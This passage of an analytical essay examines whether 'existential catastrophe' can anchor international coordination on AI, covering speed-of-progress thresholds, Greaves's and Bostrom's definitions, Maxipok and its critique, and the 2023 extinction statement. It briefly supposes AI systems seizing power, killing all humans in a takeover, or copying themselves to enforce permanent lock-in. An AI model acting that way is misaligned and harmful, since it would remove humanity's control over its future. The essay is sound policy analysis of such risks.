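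For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on the speed of progress rather than expected harm, because nobody has seen enough of this research to model the damage. A company crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They intend this as a minimum that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already implicitly accepted. OpenAI's own threshold is a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of speed, which over a year adds one extra year's worth of progress, the same as a fivefold speed-up over three months.

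A test of the rule on Mythos Preview used an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Anthropic's models took 357 days to gain 16 points between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 134 days to gain 16 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which is 2.7 times as fast. To cross the rule's threshold, Anthropic would have had to gain about 20 points in three months.

A company could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and remain well below the common one. The two are equivalent only if the faster progress lasts exactly as long as the researchers assume. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three additional years of progress, three times as much as either threshold requires, without crossing the common threshold. A company could also delay releasing a model to make its progress look slower, so the researchers suggest that auditors may need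 to see models before the public does.

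## "Existential catastrophe" as a category for coordination

Many people who propose limits on AI want above all to prevent an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an outcome, whereas the use of a nuclear weapon is an act. Defenders of the category still hope it can help actors coordinate in a similar way, by giving rivals with different values something they all want to avoid.

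### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth too early or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Fellow philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, because extinction would also destroy humanity's potential. She also shows that writing such a definition requires several choices.

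One question in defining existential catastrophe is whether to count only extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Humans evolving into a new species or moving to another planet need not be a catastrophe, so Greaves takes "humanity" to mean intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. But a definition limited to extinction leaves out outcomes that might be about as bad. For example, a nuclear war could permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian government could use advanced technology to control the world forever.

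A definition of existential catastrophe must also specify whether the loss is actual or expected. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy most of the future's actual value, nobody can be certain that the takeover is one, because the regime might still fall. The takeover counts as soon as it happens if the definition only requires the loss of most of the expected value, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Greaves prefers this second approach and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with immediate and painless extinction counting as a total loss.

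### Where the line is sharp and where it is not

Extinction is close to a yes-or-no category. The number of people alive varies by degree, but zero stands out from every other number, as it does in the rule "no gas". A few cases remain unclear. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) note in *Beyond Existential Risk* that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans began.

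The rest of the category depends on a threshold for how much potential has to be lost, which Bostrom's word "drastic" doesn't specify. Greaves calls the size of her "large fraction" somewhat "vague or arbitrary" and thinks 90% and 50% would both be reasonable.

Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the expected value of the future is currently 40. The table shows what happens if humanity becomes certain to get a future worth 50, 10 or 1.

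| Value of the future | Loss compared with the best achievable | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% gain |
| 10 | 90% | 75% loss |
| 1 | 99% | 97.5% loss |

Two governments could both promise to prevent existential catastrophes and still disagree about whether a given future was one, because they could measure the loss against either the best achievable future or the expected value of the future, and set the threshold at a 50% or 90% loss. If the best achievable future is worth 100, a future worth 1 is an existential catastrophe by either measure at either threshold. A future worth 10 is exactly at the 90% threshold when compared with the best achievable future, but between the two thresholds when compared with expected value. A future worth 50 is a borderline catastrophe at the 50% threshold by the first measure and an improvement by the second.

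People also confuse existential catastrophe with extinction, the sharp part of the category. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, MacAskill objected to a writer who treated a 20% existential risk as an 80% chance of survival, because humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship. *Is this risk actually existential*, a post on the same site, says the public often struggles to follow debates over which risks belong in the category. It argues that the classification matters less than the fact that people put too little effort into very large risks in general.

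### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposes that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule Maxipok.

Bostrom argues that if civilisation could last for billions of years and spread to other stars, delaying that expansion by a few million years would lose only a small part of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk.

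Bostrom later offered Maxipok to a wider audience, but only as a rule of thumb. He thought impartial altruism was scarce and easily wasted on projects that achieve little. A person who follows Maxipok also doesn't have to decide which acceptable future is best.

Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential catastrophe works best if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He wrote that if many equally plausible futures differ by degrees, the concept will be "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

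### The case against Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi argue that futures probably do differ by degrees. They separate two ways in which an action can improve the long-term future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If P₀ and K₀ apply when people do nothing useful and P₁ and K₁ apply when they take the action, the action adds

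(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

They give the example of governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. The world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If K₀ is 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes the future worse by 4, yet under Maxipok, governments should form it. It would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

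Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second term were always small in practice. This would follow from what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the claim that the values of possible futures cluster near zero or near some very high level, and that no action can produce a future in between. They consider three reasons to believe it.

The first is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible, so one at 1% of the achievable value might be certain to reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. Some philosophers expect very rich people to spend most of their wealth on moral goals, because they run out of things to buy for themselves. But those people might have the wrong moral goals, or collect star systems as a hobby.

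It might also be easy to reach a nearly perfect future if there is a limit to how good a future can be. Perhaps a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace would be close to that limit. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, since a world of torture seems much worse if it contains ten times as many victims. Futures could then vary from bad to far worse, and preventing extinction might do harm on average.

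The third reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use, in which case a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. More than half the people in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light and sound rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided. They warn against reasoning that good uses of resources are unlikely because most possible uses are worthless, since almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

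They also have two general objections to Dichotomy. The first is that different groups might divide up space, and some might use their share well while others waste it. If a third of resources went to the best use and the rest achieved nothing, the future would be worth a third of the maximum. The second is that someone who is unsure whether possible futures form two clusters or are spread out should give substantial probability to futures in the middle.

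A defender of Maxipok could still argue that only existential catastrophes affect the distant future, because all other changes fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that values, institutions or a division of power could become effectively permanent this century. They consider this kind of lock-in at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against the original. The first groups to settle other star systems might also be able to hold them forever, if defence is much easier than attack over such distances.

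MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people who care about the long term to work on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This category has the same weakness as "drastic" loss, since 0.1% is an arbitrary threshold on a quantity that nobody can measure. It may still help a charity choose projects, because a charity can use its own estimates. Governments would find it much harder to agree on which decisions meet the threshold.

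### Replies from the Effective Altruism Forum

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack too strong a version of Maxipok. He argues that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. One case where it fails, such as the world government example, doesn't show that a better rule is available.

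He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value that would otherwise have been possible. These lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under Maxipok. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

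Another reader, replying to *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, argued that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy. Suppose each of 1,000 territories independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well. The share used well would almost always be between 27% and 33%, so most futures without extinction would be about equally good. With only three territories, the share could easily be zero, a third or two-thirds. But the territories would have to develop independently. If they all inherited the values of one founding government, they would behave more like a single territory.

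A third reader made the coordination argument directly, writing that Maxipok is "easier to coordinate around" because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them.

This is a good argument for a category limited to extinction. It is weaker for existential catastrophe as a whole, because people with different values will disagree about which permanent political systems destroy humanity's potential. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, and that the other outcomes in Bostrom's definition are more contested. Greaves mentions philosophers who doubt that extinction would be bad, for example because of how humans treat animals,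 but no government is likely to adopt that view.

*Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong post, suggests also aiming to put the world in a position to reflect carefully on what it wants. The writer advises against committing to a particular process yet, because nobody knows what a good one requires. Rivals might find this aim easy to endorse, but they would struggle to tell whether anyone was violating it.

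### Harms that build up

Extinction brings to mind a single event, such as an engineered pandemic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms could weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. People who look only for a decisive event, such as an AI system seizing power, may overlook this gradual path.

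Suppose each of twenty developments permanently destroys 5% of the value that remains. Together they destroy about 64% of the original value. The total passes 50% at the fourteenth development, which does no more damage than the thirteenth. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a 50% loss, the whole series is one, though no single development is.

The definitions can include such a series, since neither Bostrom nor Ord requires the destruction to be sudden. But governments would have no obvious moment to act, because each development would seem too small to justify a confrontation, as with the child who wades into the water a little at a time.

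### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The best evidence that the category can bring people together is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, the signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named extinction, the sharpest part of the category, but left out permanent dictatorships and other losses of humanity's potential.

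The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were competing to build the most capable models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists also signed. The launch post *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that no executives from Meta had signed.

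The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who had worried privately could now see that many colleagues shared her concern, and that they could see this too. The cook's announcement gave the two diners similar common knowledge.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed that letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. They endorsed an aim that required nothing specific of them, but not a line that would have required them to stop. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the word "extinction" attracted them, since they might also have signed an equally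 undemanding statement about large numbers of deaths.

In the week after the statement, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The statement may have helped make such a declaration respectable, but its effect is hard to isolate because governments were already worried about AI.

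The statement did not lead companies to agree on when to stop. The signers knew that their rivals also feared extinction, but not how those rivals would respond. Each company then chose its own thresholds, and Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the statement, later dropped its pledge to pause.

### Nobody can punish a breach afterwards

A threat to punish whoever causes an existential catastrophe deters nobody, because no one could carry it out afterwards. Other states can impose sanctions after a chemical attack, but extinction would leave nobody to impose them, and a permanent takeover would leave the offender in control of everyone who might want to.

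Some existential catastrophes might not be visible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects continue to plan a rebellion that cannot succeed. The catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and discovering the truth later would only provide evidence of it. Such a catastrophe would not satisfy premise 3 of the argument for sharp categories, which requires breaches to be visible.

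States also cannot learn from a first existential catastrophe. Governments banned chemical weapons after seeing what gas did in the First World War, and they saw at Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon does to a city. They have to coordinate against an existential catastrophe before it happens, based on its probability.

Probability is continuous, and each government would estimate it privately. Suppose governments agree to stop any AI project with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. One government puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 3%. Even if their estimates were much closer, each would have to guess whether the other's was above 1%. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, this uncertainty is how coordination on a threshold breaks down.

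A safe outcome would do little to settle the disagreement, because the first government gave it a probability of 99.5% and the second gave it 97%. It would take 91 such projects, all independent and all safe, for the evidence to favour the lower risk estimate by ten to one. A disputed death toll is easier to resolve, because investigators can look for more bodies and documents.

A jointly appointed panel could publish one estimate, and governments could agree to act on it even if they privately disagreed. But they would be agreeing to stop a valuable project because of an estimate that later events would probably not confirm. A government that wanted to continue could easily find experts with a lower estimate.

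"Existential catastrophe" can give people an aim without giving them a trigger, an observable event that serves as everyone's signal to act. Governments need triggers they can observe before the catastrophe, such as the crossing of one of the proposed red lines on what AI systems may do. If they chose such a trigger, coordination would depend mainly on how sharp it was, and the boundary of the catastrophe could stay vague.

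### How a shared aim could help

Defenders of the category can reply that rivals must agree on what they are trying to prevent before they can agree on a trigger. An example with invented numbers partly supports this.

Suppose two governments follow Maxipok and care only about avoiding existential catastrophe. Each can race to build advanced AI or hold back. Each government that races adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Each also fears that if its rival races alone, the rival has a 10% chance of establishing a permanent dictatorship. It can halve that chance by racing too. The table shows the existential risk one government sees in each case, in percentage points, with the risks added together for simplicity.

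| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The government holds back** | 0 | 12 |
| **The government races** | 2 | 9 |

The government should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races, even though racing makes extinction more likely. This is a coordination game, and by the earlier formula for risk dominance, each government will hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Two governments that sincerely follow Maxipok could therefore race each other. A visible limit on what counts as racing would help them, because neither wants to break it while the other complies.

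Now suppose that each government also values the lead for its own sake, and would accept 3 extra percentage points of existential risk to have it. Racing alone then looks better than joint restraint, so each races whatever the other does. Without penalties, a shared fear of extinction isn't enough to stop them.

The result again depends on the probability. If each racer added 4 points instead of 2, racing alone would no longer be worth it, and the governments would be back in a coordination game. Two governments that agree extinction would be terrible and value the lead equally may still disagree about whether restraint is in their interest if they estimate the probability differently.

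Fear of permanent dictatorship gives each of these governments a reason to race if it expects the other to. If they counted only extinction, each would see 2 points of risk from its own racing whatever its rival did, so a government that cared only about extinction would never race. Rivals may therefore find a narrower aim easier to share, although they would have to set aside outcomes that some of them consider just as bad.

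A shared aim could also make it easier to revise an outdated trigger, such as a limit on computing power. If governments agree that the limit is meant to prevent extinction, they can argue about which new number would serve that purpose. Without such agreement, each is more likely to see a proposed change as a rival's attempt to gain an advantage.

But states don't always need the same aim to observe the same red line. Some people observe the red line against using nuclear weapons because they fear retaliation, and others because they think crossing it would be wrong. Similarly, Meta published a threshold for AI-enabled cyberattacks although none of its executives had signed the statement on extinction.

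Climate diplomacy is a closer precedent for turning a general aim into a specific limit. In a 1992 treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming would be dangerous. They did not recognise 2°C as the limit until the Copenhagen Accord 17 years later, and even then they did not agree on cuts large enough to meet it. Governments could at least measure the warming during those years, whereas they would have no comparable way to measure how close they were to an existential catastrophe.
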